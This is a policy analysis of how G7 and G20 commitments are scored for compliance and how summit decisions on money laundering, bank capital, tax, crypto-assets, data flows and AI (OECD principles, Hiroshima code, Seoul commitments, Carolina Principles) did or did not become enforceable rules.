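Average compliance across six commitments was 91%, up from 83% at the interim stage. Compliance with the commitment on equal opportunities at work also rose, from 88% in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025), because Italy's score rose from 0 to +1.

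Scott puts the average for the 22 commitments at 74%, a little below the G7's 78% for all subjects. That cannot be a simple average of the yearly results, the lowest of which is 72%. Suppose 2000, 2018, 2023 and 2024 had only one assessed commitment each, and the other 18 all scored 72%. The average would still be

(100 + 75 + 97 + 94 + 18 × 72) / 22 = 75.5%

and including the stronger 2025 results would raise it. Scott's results by member run from 90% for the United Kingdom down to 51% for Italy, and they average 77%. The 74% may rest on a weighting that Scott does not describe, or it may be a mistake. The G7's record on technology is probably about as good as its record on other subjects.

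For AI alone, Kirton reports average compliance of 92% and concludes that governments carry out what G7 leaders promise together. This average covers four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made from 2018 to 2023. One of the four was to "continue to explore ways" to advance work on AI, which a government could hardly fail to do, and it scored 100%. So did an instruction to ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of 2023, which they met but could easily have missed.

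### Which promises analysts check

The secondary selection criteria probably raise the average scores. Commitments that governments can keep within a year are often easier, and choosing subjects with plenty of public information makes a member less likely to get −1 for lack of evidence.

Analysts assess only some commitments, which also limits what the AI results cover. At Charlevoix in 2018, G7 leaders made 24 AI commitments, including several on privacy, cybersecurity and safety, but analysts assessed only a promise to support retraining programmes. In 2025 they assessed promises to help small firms adopt AI and to use it in energy systems. None of the G7's assessed AI commitments required a government to restrain its own developers in a way that would weaken their competitive position. The scores so far therefore do not measure whether governments keep the kind of promise in the restraint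 game.

The groups try to make their samples representative. *G7 France: The Évian Summit* explains that the sample of 20 commitments from the 2025 summit followed the distribution of subjects and Canada's priorities as host. Six of the 20 were digital, compared with nearly half of all the summit's commitments. But even a sample that matches a declaration's mix of subjects may contain promises that are more or less demanding than those in the declaration as a whole.

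### Attempts to measure ambition

Researchers in the G7 group noticed long ago that some promises are easy to keep. In *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, Juricevic (2000) rated how far each promise would change the status quo, so "we will continue to" counted as no change. The Global Governance Program considers such a full assessment very time-consuming. In March 2026, Kirton added a shortcut to the manual that sorts promises by their verbs. Promises to do more than before count as high ambition, and promises to do no more than before count as low.

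Kirton applied this to the interim results for the 2025 G7 summit. Twelve of the 20 assessed commitments were highly ambitious and averaged 78%. For the other eight, Kirton halved the compliance average, which gave 35%, and then combined the two groups:

0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 35% = 61%

The adjustment lowers the summit's overall result from 75% to 61%. Halving is an arbitrary penalty, but it shows the effect of easy promises on the result.

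The manual mistakenly compares a 78% compliance rate for ambitious promises with a 35% rate for unambitious ones. The 35% already includes the penalty, which halved it from about 70%, so the real gap is about eight percentage points. The manual calls the larger gap a possible paradox, since ambitious promises should be harder to keep.

Even that gap may come from how the verbs are sorted. "Promote" counts as high ambition and "develop a roadmap" as low, so New Delhi's promise to promote cooperation on AI would count as ambitious. In the final results for 2025, a promise to promote investment in quantum technology scored 100%, while a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets scored 31%. Almost any grant or speech promotes investment, but the roadmap was a specific product that members could fail to deliver.

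### What governments would have done anyway

Under the manual, compliance requires new or altered effort, but analysts do not have to show that the summit caused it. A government that fulfils a promise by chance may still count as complying. Not having to prove causation makes the work manageable, but it also means that a score reflects what happened after a summit, which may have little to do with the summit.

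Some actions cited as evidence of compliance came within days of the summit declaration. Argentina's seminar on web accessibility took place 11 days after leaders adopted the New Delhi declaration, so the organisers had very probably planned it beforehand. In the Rome assessment, Dawe and colleagues credit Argentina with two grant programmes dated 1 November 2021, the day after the summit declaration.

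Countries outside the G20 provide another comparison. Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had not made the New Delhi promise, but they joined Argentina and Australia in adopting the Council of Europe's AI convention. Analysts could score similar non-members by the same rule to see how much of the 100% score reflects a general rise in AI diplomacy. Scoring each member for the year before the summit would also help. Without either comparison, the results cannot show that a declaration changed what governments did.

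### The case for the scores

The researchers have reasonable answers to part of this criticism. Their reports list each action with its date and source, so readers who disagree with a score can work out their own. All the examples of doubtful evidence above come from the groups' own pages. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen add that volunteers write the reports without direct funding, and that the group will revise scores if new material appears.

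The method does not always produce high scores. On the Rio commitments, the United States failed eight of 13 and averaged 27%, while Brazil and the European Union reached 92%. Scores would not vary this much if any government could earn a high one by issuing press releases. Scoring missing evidence as −1 is strict, perhaps too strict for governments that publish little. Wu and Kaur caution that a −1 does not necessarily mean unwillingness, since some policies take several years.

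Kirton also argues in the manual that leaders would not spend so much time negotiating, and risk their reputations on, commitments they did not intend to keep. This is a fair point about sincerity, but leaders might argue for weeks over a text to make sure that it requires nothing new of them.

At the 2015 G7 summit, the German chancellor Angela Merkel cited the University of Toronto's finding of about 80% compliance and noted that Germany, at 87%, came off "pretty well" (reprinted in Rudolph and MacKellar). A published ranking might therefore create some of the reputational pressure that a G20 or G7 declaration lacks. However, Merkel was citing a good result, and a government with a poor one can choose not to mention it.

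The scores are most useful for spotting clear failures and for comparing members on the same commitment, where the same rule applies to all of them. They are much less useful for comparing summits or subjects.

### What seems to raise compliance

The groups have also looked for wording and circumstances associated with higher compliance. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* describes how analysts code each commitment for "catalysts", features that experts and practitioners think affect compliance. The manual lists more than 20 catalysts, including deadlines, numerical targets, promises of money and references to an international organisation.

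Early advice on technology rested on very few cases. *G20 Performance on the Digital Economy*, which Williams wrote for the 2019 Osaka summit, found that compliance averaged 43% for four digital commitments made at Hangzhou in 2016 and reached 95% for one made at Hamburg in 2017. (Williams gives the overall average as 57%, but these figures average 53%.) Only Hamburg was preceded by a meeting of digital ministers, so Williams recommended holding such meetings regularly. But Hamburg's single commitment could have scored well for many other reasons, including how the analysts interpreted it.

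Kirton draws on more data. In studies of particular subjects, ministerial meetings were associated with higher compliance on climate, employment, infrastructure and the environment. Short deadlines and a reference to the main international organisation also helped on climate. Among digital commitments, those about AI had higher compliance than others. For six subjects that the G20 can pair with a specialist organisation, such as taxation with the OECD, compliance averaged 74%, against 71% overall. Orchestration theory predicts higher compliance on such subjects, but the three-point difference is small, and the six include finance, where the G20 has the longest experience.

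Kirton also suggests that making more commitments on a subject goes with keeping a larger share of them. Macroeconomic policy fits this pattern, with 530 commitments and 81% compliance, but development has the second-highest number of commitments, 415, and only 68% compliance. The sample for technology is still small, as analysts had assessed 19 of 150 digital commitments, going by the yearly figures in Kirton's table (the text gives a total of 250).

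All these findings are correlations. Leaders may set deadlines mainly for work already on schedule, and ministers may meet most often on subjects where their governments already agree. A clearer test would compare promises of similar difficulty that differ in only one feature, with analysts scoring them under a rule fixed in advance.

Rapson and Kirton (2024) built online simulators that use past scores to predict compliance with new commitments, so that summit organisers can concentrate on the commitments at risk. The predictions depend on how analysts have rated governments. If analysts gave high marks for attending conferences, a simulator will predict success for the next commitment that a conference can satisfy.

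## Case histories of G20 and G7 decisions that became enforceable rules, and some that did not

Compliance scores usually cover about a year after a summit, but some summit decisions take a decade to become national law. Following a decision for that long shows who wrote the detailed rules and why reluctant governments adopted them.

### Money laundering

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989, according to FATF's own history (2019). They asked it to study money laundering, which means disguising criminal profits as lawful income, and to propose further measures. The leaders left the rules for banks to experts from the 16 founding members, who within a year wrote the 40 recommendations in FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990). In 1991 the European Community adopted a similar directive, which required member states to make banks identify customers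 and report suspicious transactions.

FATF added enforcement later. Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes the results. In 2000 it also began naming countries it considered uncooperative. It now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix weaknesses by agreed deadlines under closer monitoring (FATF, 2026). For countries on the "black list", FATF asks governments to order extra checks or stronger countermeasures.

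FATF cannot fine anyone, so the penalties come from banks and governments. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, banks moved business away from blacklisted countries, and businesses and politicians in those countries then pressed their governments to pass laws that met FATF's standards. Japan has also given the blacklist legal force. A Japanese government order names Iran and North Korea, so crypto exchanges and certain other firms must check some transactions with those countries more strictly, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026).

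In October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, after two to four years on it. Vietnam has moved more slowly. The deadlines for ten items in its plan had all expired by May 2025, and FATF is threatening further steps if it sees no progress by February 2027. Removal is good evidence that a country changed its laws and supervision, but weak evidence that criminals laundered less money. Politics also affects which countries come under pressure. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but Russia is not on the black list, which still contains only Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

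### Bank capital

In banking, the G20 could turn to an existing technical body. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors with its own staff, wrote the Basel III standards after the 2008 financial crisis. G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul in November 2010.

Basel III requires banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Under the old rules, a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets could hold as little as €2 billion in common equity, the most reliable form of capital. Basel III raised that minimum to €4.5 billion and added a buffer of €2.5 billion. A bank that draws on the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

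The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force of their own. The EU wrote them into a regulation and a directive in 2013, and American regulators issued their own rules that year. The committee then compared each member's rules with the agreed text and published grades. China and Brazil amended their rules during their assessments.

It was harder to get the larger members to change their rules. In 2014 the committee judged the US capital rules "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU received that grade partly because it exempted many derivatives trades with non-financial companies from a capital charge, and it has kept the exemption.

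Bank capital resembles the restraint game, because each government can help its own banks by letting them hold less capital. Governments nevertheless raised their requirements, even though they faced no formal penalty for failing to do so. The crisis probably explains much of this, as governments had just paid for bank rescues and wanted safer banks for their own sake. Supervisors can also restrict foreign banks whose home rules they distrust.

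Governments were slower to adopt the last part of Basel III, which the committee finished in December 2017. The committee postponed its start date from 2022 to 2023. The EU applied most of the package in 2025, the United Kingdom postponed it to 2027, and the United States had not adopted it by the end of 2025. In March 2026 British and Japanese regulators reaffirmed their commitment to "full, timely, and consistent implementation", according to Regulation Asia's news summary page *Financial Stability Board*. The same month, the page reported that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) saw progress slowing on the G20's post-crisis reforms.

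### Corporate tax

In 2013 G20 leaders endorsed an OECD plan against profit shifting, in which multinational companies book profits where taxes are low. Many of the loopholes were in the more than 3,000 bilateral tax treaties, which would have taken decades to renegotiate one by one. So the OECD's members and partners negotiated a single convention that amends existing treaties. The convention changes a treaty only if both governments have joined the convention and listed that treaty.

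The convention took effect in 2018. More than 100 countries and territories have signed it, though the United States has not, and it has changed well over 1,000 treaties. It is an unusually clear case of a political request becoming binding law, since tax authorities and courts apply the amended treaties.

The project's second phase included a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed to it, and G20 leaders endorsed it in Rome. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, the group owes another €10 million. The low-tax country can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

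A tax haven that stays out therefore loses revenue and doesn't save its companies any tax. This penalty requires neither a court nor the haven's consent. By January 2025, 55 countries and territories had passed or introduced legislation.

The penalty worked less well against the United States. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force there, and Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt groups with American parents, and the United States dropped the threatened taxes. More than 140 countries and territories accepted the exemption in January 2026. A country can still charge American groups a top-up tax on profits earned within its borders, but other countries can no longer collect what that country leaves untaxed. The official justification is that the United States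 has its own minimum tax on foreign profits.

A companion plan to let countries tax part of the profits of the largest companies, including American technology firms, according to where their customers live fared worse. The OECD published a draft convention in 2023. For it to take effect, at least 30 countries holding 600 of 999 points between them had to ratify it, with points allotted by where the companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 points, leaving 513 for all other countries, so the convention stalled without American support. In October 2026 the participating countries asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

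### Crypto-assets: two requests with different results

G20 governments have pursued both tax reporting and financial regulation for crypto-assets. The OECD started the tax work before the G20 endorsed it. The OECD's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and Amendments to the Common Reporting Standard* (2022) says the G20 "mandated" the framework in April 2021, but the finance ministers' text from that month, reprinted in the OECD's *Bringing Tax Transparency to Crypto-Assets* (2024), only supports the OECD's "ongoing work to explore proposals".

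The G20's later requests had a clearer effect. In 2022 leaders asked the Global Forum, the OECD-hosted body that monitors tax transparency, to spread the new framework, and in 2023 they asked it for a common timetable. The Global Forum set up a working group and decided how to identify the countries that needed to take part. To obtain their commitments, it could reuse the process it had developed for the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities exchange data on bank accounts.

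The crypto framework works similarly. If a resident of Brazil uses a crypto exchange in Japan, the exchange identifies the customer and reports the transactions to Japan's tax authority, which sends the data to Brazil's. Japan needs a law that requires exchanges to report, an international agreement that allows the transfer, and a way to check that exchanges comply. Both tax authorities have to protect the data. The OECD's detailed rules and official commentary define crypto-assets and reportable transactions, so legislators don't have to write their own definitions.

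By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to the framework, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). By July 2024, 58 jurisdictions had declared that they would work towards exchanging data by 2027, subject to their own legislative procedures. Australia, Canada, Mexico and Singapore were among them but now plan to start in 2028, and the United States plans to start in 2029, according to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks. Switzerland had also aimed for 2027, but in November 2026 its government approved 57 partners for exchanges from 2028, according to Faridi's *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (2026). Switzerland will send data only to partners that express interest and meet the OECD's standards.

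The older bank-account standard gives some idea of what to expect. In 2024 tax authorities exchanged data on 171 million accounts. Reviewers found that 97% of 118 jurisdictions had laws fully or substantially in line with the standard. Counting laws alone would overstate its success, because when reviewers examined how well the system worked in practice, they rated only 68 of 108 jurisdictions "on track" and found 21 "non-compliant".

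The OECD also attributes at least €135 billion in extra revenue to information exchange and related measures, such as voluntary disclosure and offshore investigations. The G20 was not solely responsible for this revenue. A 2010 American law imposed a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and many banks had built reporting systems before the G20 endorsed a common standard.

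Financial regulation of crypto-assets has advanced less evenly. Under India's presidency in 2023, the G20 asked the FSB to coordinate a framework, and the FSB published it that July. The framework consists of high-level recommendations that do not bind anyone. It also covers stablecoins, crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value, usually against the dollar. FSB (2025) reviewed adoption, counting the EU as one jurisdiction:

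| Stage in August 2025 | Crypto-asset activities | Global stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | 11 | 5 |
| Rules proposed or under public discussion | 8 | 10 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 |
| No framework | 6 | 11 |

Only four of the 11 jurisdictions with final rules for crypto-asset activities are G20 members: the EU, Indonesia, Japan and Türkiye. The EU and Japan are the only G20 members with final rules for stablecoins. India, which held the presidency when the G20 made the request, had no framework for either. The "no framework" label can mislead, because it includes China and Saudi Arabia, which prohibit crypto-asset activities.

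The FSB can take little credit for several of the 11, because Japan, Bermuda and Thailand had passed their main laws by 2018 and the EU adopted its regulation shortly before the FSB published its recommendations. Even final rules often fell short of the recommendations. The United States did not answer the review's questionnaire because it was rewriting its own policy, and it passed a stablecoin law in July 2025.

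The FSB also found that most jurisdictions apply money-laundering rules to crypto-assets first, then add consumer and market protections, and only later address financial stability more thoroughly. This order is consistent with the pressure each body can apply, since FATF can put a country on a list while the FSB can only publish a review. But FATF also started about four years earlier, so the order doesn't prove that the threat of listing caused it. That threat hasn't produced uniform rules either. 品傳媒 reports that in July 2026 FATF still found wide gaps in how countries license crypto companies. In October it began a special review of countries with large crypto sectors, with the first results due in June 2027.

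### Data flows and the Osaka Track

In January 2019 the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely under rules that protect privacy, security and intellectual property. He launched the Osaka Track at that year's G20 summit to turn the idea into international rules. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the launch statement had 24 signatories, which did not include India, Indonesia or South Africa. The EU, the United States and China signed, according to the New Zealand Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *G20 Osaka Track international agreement on cross border data flows*.

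The signatories of the Osaka statement disagreed about data rules. Palit (2019), of the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, noted that China wanted more discussion before trade talks covered data flows and storage, a position close to that of the three absent countries. The Third World Network, an advocacy group, describes China siding with India and South Africa against Japan and Australia during the negotiation of the leaders' declaration. China could easily sign the separate Osaka statement because it required only further efforts to make rules. In 2021 China passed two laws that tightened its controls on sending data abroad.

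The signatories hoped to give "political impetus" to talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to Digital Watch's *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy*. Those talks produced a text in July 2024 without a rule guaranteeing free data flows. The United States had withdrawn its support for such a rule in 2023 and did not endorse the text. Some governments made binding promises on data flows in smaller trade agreements instead. Japan signed one with the United States in October 2019, and another with the EU took effect in 2024.

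The phrase "data free flow with trust" has outlasted the plan for the Osaka Track. Kono (2025), a former Japanese digital minister, still presents it as a basis for cooperation in the essay *Data Free Flow With Trust*. The three countries that did not join the Osaka statement each later held the G20 presidency. According to Policy Innovation Lab's *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026), Indonesia promoted dialogue on common ground, India reaffirmed the phrase but emphasised data for development, and South Africa stressed countries' ability to govern their own data. The G7 moved the practical work to the OECD, where an expert group has met since 2024. The group may still produce useful guidance, but the Osaka Track has not led to a binding global rule.

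### Comparing the cases

| Case | Technical secretariat | Precise text | Peer review | Penalty for outsiders | Largest powers agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Listing; banks pull back | Mostly | Laws in most countries |
| Basel III | Yes | Yes, with numbers | Yes, graded | Informal | Yes in 2010; less since 2017 | Higher capital; delays to the last part |
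| Convention amending tax treaties | Yes | Yes | Yes, on core points | Little | No; the US stayed out | Binding changes to over 1,000 treaties |
| Minimum tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other countries collect the tax | Until 2025 | National laws, with an exemption for US groups |
| Tax on digital companies' profits | Yes | Yes | Not reached | Threat of national digital taxes | No | Stalled |
| Crypto tax reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, at an early stage | Pressure from the Global Forum | Broadly; the US starts late | 75 commitments; first exchanges due in 2027 |
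| FSB crypto rules | Yes | No, high-level | Yes | None | Only in general terms | Uneven |
| Osaka Track | None of its own | No | No | None | No | No binding global rule |

All the clear successes had a technical secretariat and a precise text, as orchestration theory would predict. The stalled tax on digital companies' profits also had both, so these two features are not enough for success. Peer review helped correct technical departures from Basel III, but it did not make the EU give up an exemption it wanted to keep.

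The minimum tax best shows the effect of power, because only one condition changed much. In 2025 the OECD's staff and the 15% rate were still in place, and dozens of countries were passing laws to implement the tax. But the American position changed, and within a year so did the rules for American groups. A penalty that works against a small tax haven may fail against a country that can retaliate.

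Not every large power always has to agree, though. The treaty convention spread without the United States because any two willing governments could use it to amend the treaty between them. By contrast, the tax on digital companies' profits could not take effect without American ratification.

These eight cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Governments are more likely to pay for a secretariat, accept a precise text and allow inspections when they already agree, so the conditions tend to occur together. The cases also aren't independent, since OECD staff worked on four of them. All eight are well known partly because of how they turned out, and a random sample of G20 requests would probably include many that technical bodies answered with a report nobody used.

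Seven of the eight cases come from finance or tax, where governments have unusual advantages. Banks need licences and access to foreign banks, and they already keep detailed records. A government can therefore enforce a rule through a fairly small number of supervised firms, and a foreign bank that loses access to dollars suffers almost immediately. The eighth case, the Osaka Track, also lacked a precise text and agreement on the substance, so its failure doesn't show whether the finance model would work elsewhere.

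## What became of intergovernmental declarations on AI

Governments began agreeing on texts about AI only in the late 2010s, so summit decisions have had less time to become law than in banking or tax. It is also harder to tell what the declarations caused, because companies and legislators were already working on many of the same ideas. The best evidence is usually in the wording and the dates, such as when a law repeats a declaration's phrases or a company publishes a promised document just before the deadline.

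### The OECD Recommendation and the G20 AI Principles

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and campaign groups helped the OECD prepare its Recommendation on AI. The OECD's members and six other countries adopted it on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles for AI systems: benefit to people and the planet, respect for human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations on government policy, covering areas such as research funding and training for workers.

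Eighteen days after the OECD adopted its AI principles, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, reproduced them as the G20 AI Principles and named the OECD text as their source. G20 leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit later that month and described them as non-binding. China, India and Russia, which had not adopted the OECD text, endorsed the G20 version.

The OECD text clearly led to the G20 one, but the effect of either on national policy is much less clear. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, six weeks before the OECD acted. The preamble to the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, refers to those guidelines when it lists ethical principles. In China, a government-appointed committee published eight principles on 17 June 2019, about a week after the Tsukuba meeting, too soon for the G20 text to have been the main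 inspiration. The European, Chinese and OECD texts all cover fairness, privacy, safety and responsibility. All three groups were probably drawing on the same discussion among researchers and companies.

The OECD also keeps a database of more than 1,000 national AI policies. It shows how active governments have been, but not how much the Recommendation influenced them, since many would have written an AI strategy without it. The G20's compliance scores have the same weakness.

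### A definition that spread into law

The influence of the OECD's definition of an AI system is much easier to trace, because several laws repeat its wording and legislators are unlikely to have arrived at the same long sentence independently. The US Congress used the 2019 version almost word for word in a law that took effect in January 2021. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and the Council of Europe's AI convention repeats the new version nearly verbatim. Colorado's 2024 AI law and South Korea's AI law also follow it closely.

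The EU AI Act also uses the revised definition, with small changes. According to its preamble, the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations, to give legal certainty and encourage other countries to accept it. But the drafts show that the Act and the organisations' work influenced each other.

| Text | Objectives | How the system works |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions |
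| European Commission proposal, April 2021 | "human-defined" | Generates outputs, which now include content |
| EU governments' draft, December 2022 | "a given set" | Infers how to achieve the objectives, and produces outputs including content |
| European Parliament's draft, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Generates predictions, recommendations or decisions |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Infers how to generate outputs, including content |
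| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | The same as the OECD's |

The EU used both words before the OECD did: the Commission added "content" two and a half years earlier, and the EU governments' draft had "infers" a year earlier. The OECD still deserves part of the credit for "infers", because its experts described AI systems in 2019 as using "model inference". European officials also took part in the OECD's revision while they were negotiating the Act. The final definition is more accurately described as joint work by the OECD and the EU than as an OECD definition the EU adopted.

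The format game would predict this. Legislators need some definition, few of them care much about the exact words, and a company that sells software in several countries benefits if they all use the same definition. A precise text from a respected body gives everyone an obvious choice without anyone having to enforce it.

The agreement is also shallow, since a definition imposes no duties. The EU attaches extensive obligations to the definition, while the American law of 2021 mainly organises federal research. The same words can also be interpreted differently. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that exclude some simple prediction systems from the definition, but an American or Korean court need not interpret it that way. China endorsed the G20 principles but took another approach to definitions. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to technology that can produce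 text, images, audio or video.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit, and on 30 October that year they published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing for risks before and after release, reporting what systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. The tenth is to support the development and use of international technical standards, so the G7 already expected standards bodies to work out the details.

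Much of the code repeated commitments that companies had already made. In July 2023 seven American developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House to test their models, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. A company that tested its models in 2024 may have been following that earlier promise or its own policy rather than the code.

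The more original part came later. With the G7's backing, the OECD wrote a common questionnaire about the code, tried it out with 20 organisations in 2024 and opened it to everyone in February 2025. The questions cover seven subjects:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it tells the public about its advanced systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
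- how it marks or traces AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
- how it uses AI for wider social benefit.

About 20 organisations answered in the first round of reporting under the Hiroshima process, and the OECD published their reports in April 2025. The respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with a large group of Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Japan's government had launched the process and promoted it at home, which probably helps explain the strong Japanese turnout. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not take part in that round.

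The OECD analysed 20 of the reports in September 2025. Many organisations described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, alongside other forms of evaluation. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish more than those that sell to other businesses, which often share information with customers privately. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside a few large technology companies.

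These findings rest on companies' own accounts of what they do. The scheme has no audit, and an organisation that does not respond faces no penalty. The OECD also did not test whether the code changed anything by comparing the answers with the same companies' practices before 2023. The reports probably added little to the long documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already published about their models and safety policies. They may have added more for companies that had published less, and they make it easier to compare organisations on the same questions.

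Governments have also used the code in their own guidance. In its 2024 AI guidelines for businesses, which are also voluntary, Japan asks developers of advanced systems to follow the Hiroshima principles. Under the EU AI Act, officials must take "international approaches" into account when they help to draw up codes of practice for general-purpose models, but the Act does not name the G7.

### The Seoul commitments

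In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. The two host governments negotiated and announced the commitments, but only companies made them.

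The central promise was that each company would publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all, which might mean losing its lead over competitors.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published safety policies of this kind in 2025, all of them among the 20 signatories. IBM, Mistral and Zhipu were among the signatories not on the list. The dates help to separate the companies that the commitments influenced from those that would have acted anyway:

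| When the first policy appeared | Companies | What the timing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (four days before) | Seoul cannot explain the first two; Google may have timed its policy for the summit |
| Between the summits | Magic and Naver | Some influence is plausible |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (in draft) | The deadline probably mattered |

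The deadline probably explains why so many policies appeared in the month it fell. In this case, a summit seems to have changed what companies did, at least on paper. The content of the policies still varied a great deal. xAI's draft, for example, applied only to future models.

Companies can also revise their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable from OpenAI's point of view, since its own restraint would then protect the public less, but the same reasoning leads restraint to break down in the prisoner's dilemma.

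Nobody has authority to decide whether a company has kept its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting them, and the dispute went no further. A UK parliamentary committee has since asked ministers whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

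Later laws require some of what the companies promised in Seoul. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December 2025. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do so.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code of practice | California law |
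|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | The 20 signatories | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Full duties for developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue |
| Framework | Publish one | Under the code, write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Write, publish and follow one |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy | Under the code, do not proceed | Do what the company's own framework requires |
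| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California. A company could gain far more than $1 million by releasing a model a month earlier. The Californian penalty may still matter, because a finding that a company broke its own published safety rules would be embarrassing and could help people who sue it.

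The resemblance between these laws and the Seoul commitments does not prove that the commitments caused them. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the companies made their promises, and had agreed on its main terms the previous December. A Californian senator had proposed compulsory safety protocols in February 2024, in a bill that the governor later vetoed. The commitments probably made the later rules easier to pass. Once most large developers had written a framework, complying with a law that required one took less extra work, so they had less reason to oppose it. The commitments may have shaped the EU code of practice more directly, since its drafters could draw on frameworks that companies had already published.

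### The Carolina Principles

The United States used its 2026 G20 presidency to argue for less regulation. Before technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI (Stan 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, citing Reuters). Stan points out that the request concerned procedure, because without new bodies nobody would be able to write the rules that Washington dislikes. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The EU already had the AI Act and, with it, an AI Office, the kind of institution the United States was arguing against.

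On 2 September, G20 ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said every G20 member had agreed, and The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* reports that China and Russia were among them. The United States had not invited South Africa to take part in its G20 year. The principles are non-binding, and leaders are due to consider them at the Miami summit in December.

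The ministers agreed on 24 aims in three groups, covering a technology's research, testing and wide use. They aim to fund basic research, simplify grant applications, speed up permits for pilot projects and let companies test products under relaxed rules with official supervision. When they regulate, they aim to "consider the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning the benefits people lose when a useful product arrives late or not at all. The principles do not mention AI by name or use the word "safety", although "secure" and "trustworthy" appear several times.

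#### New institutions

The principles favour existing rules for each sector and limit new regulation to gaps that existing law cannot adequately fill. A health regulator would therefore oversee AI in medical devices, and a financial regulator would oversee AI in lending. The Star describes the principles as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but they contain no such clause. A government that follows the principles has less need of a separate AI regulator, but it could still set one up and argue that no existing body covers frontier models.

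Washington may have asked for an explicit ban on new bodies and dropped it to win consensus, or it may have been content with the softer wording from the start. The first American draft would show which, and how much Canada, the EU and others changed. Phrases about public trust, fundamental freedoms and "a balance of risk considerations and opportunities" are close to Canada's stated position, but they are common in such texts and someone else may have proposed them.

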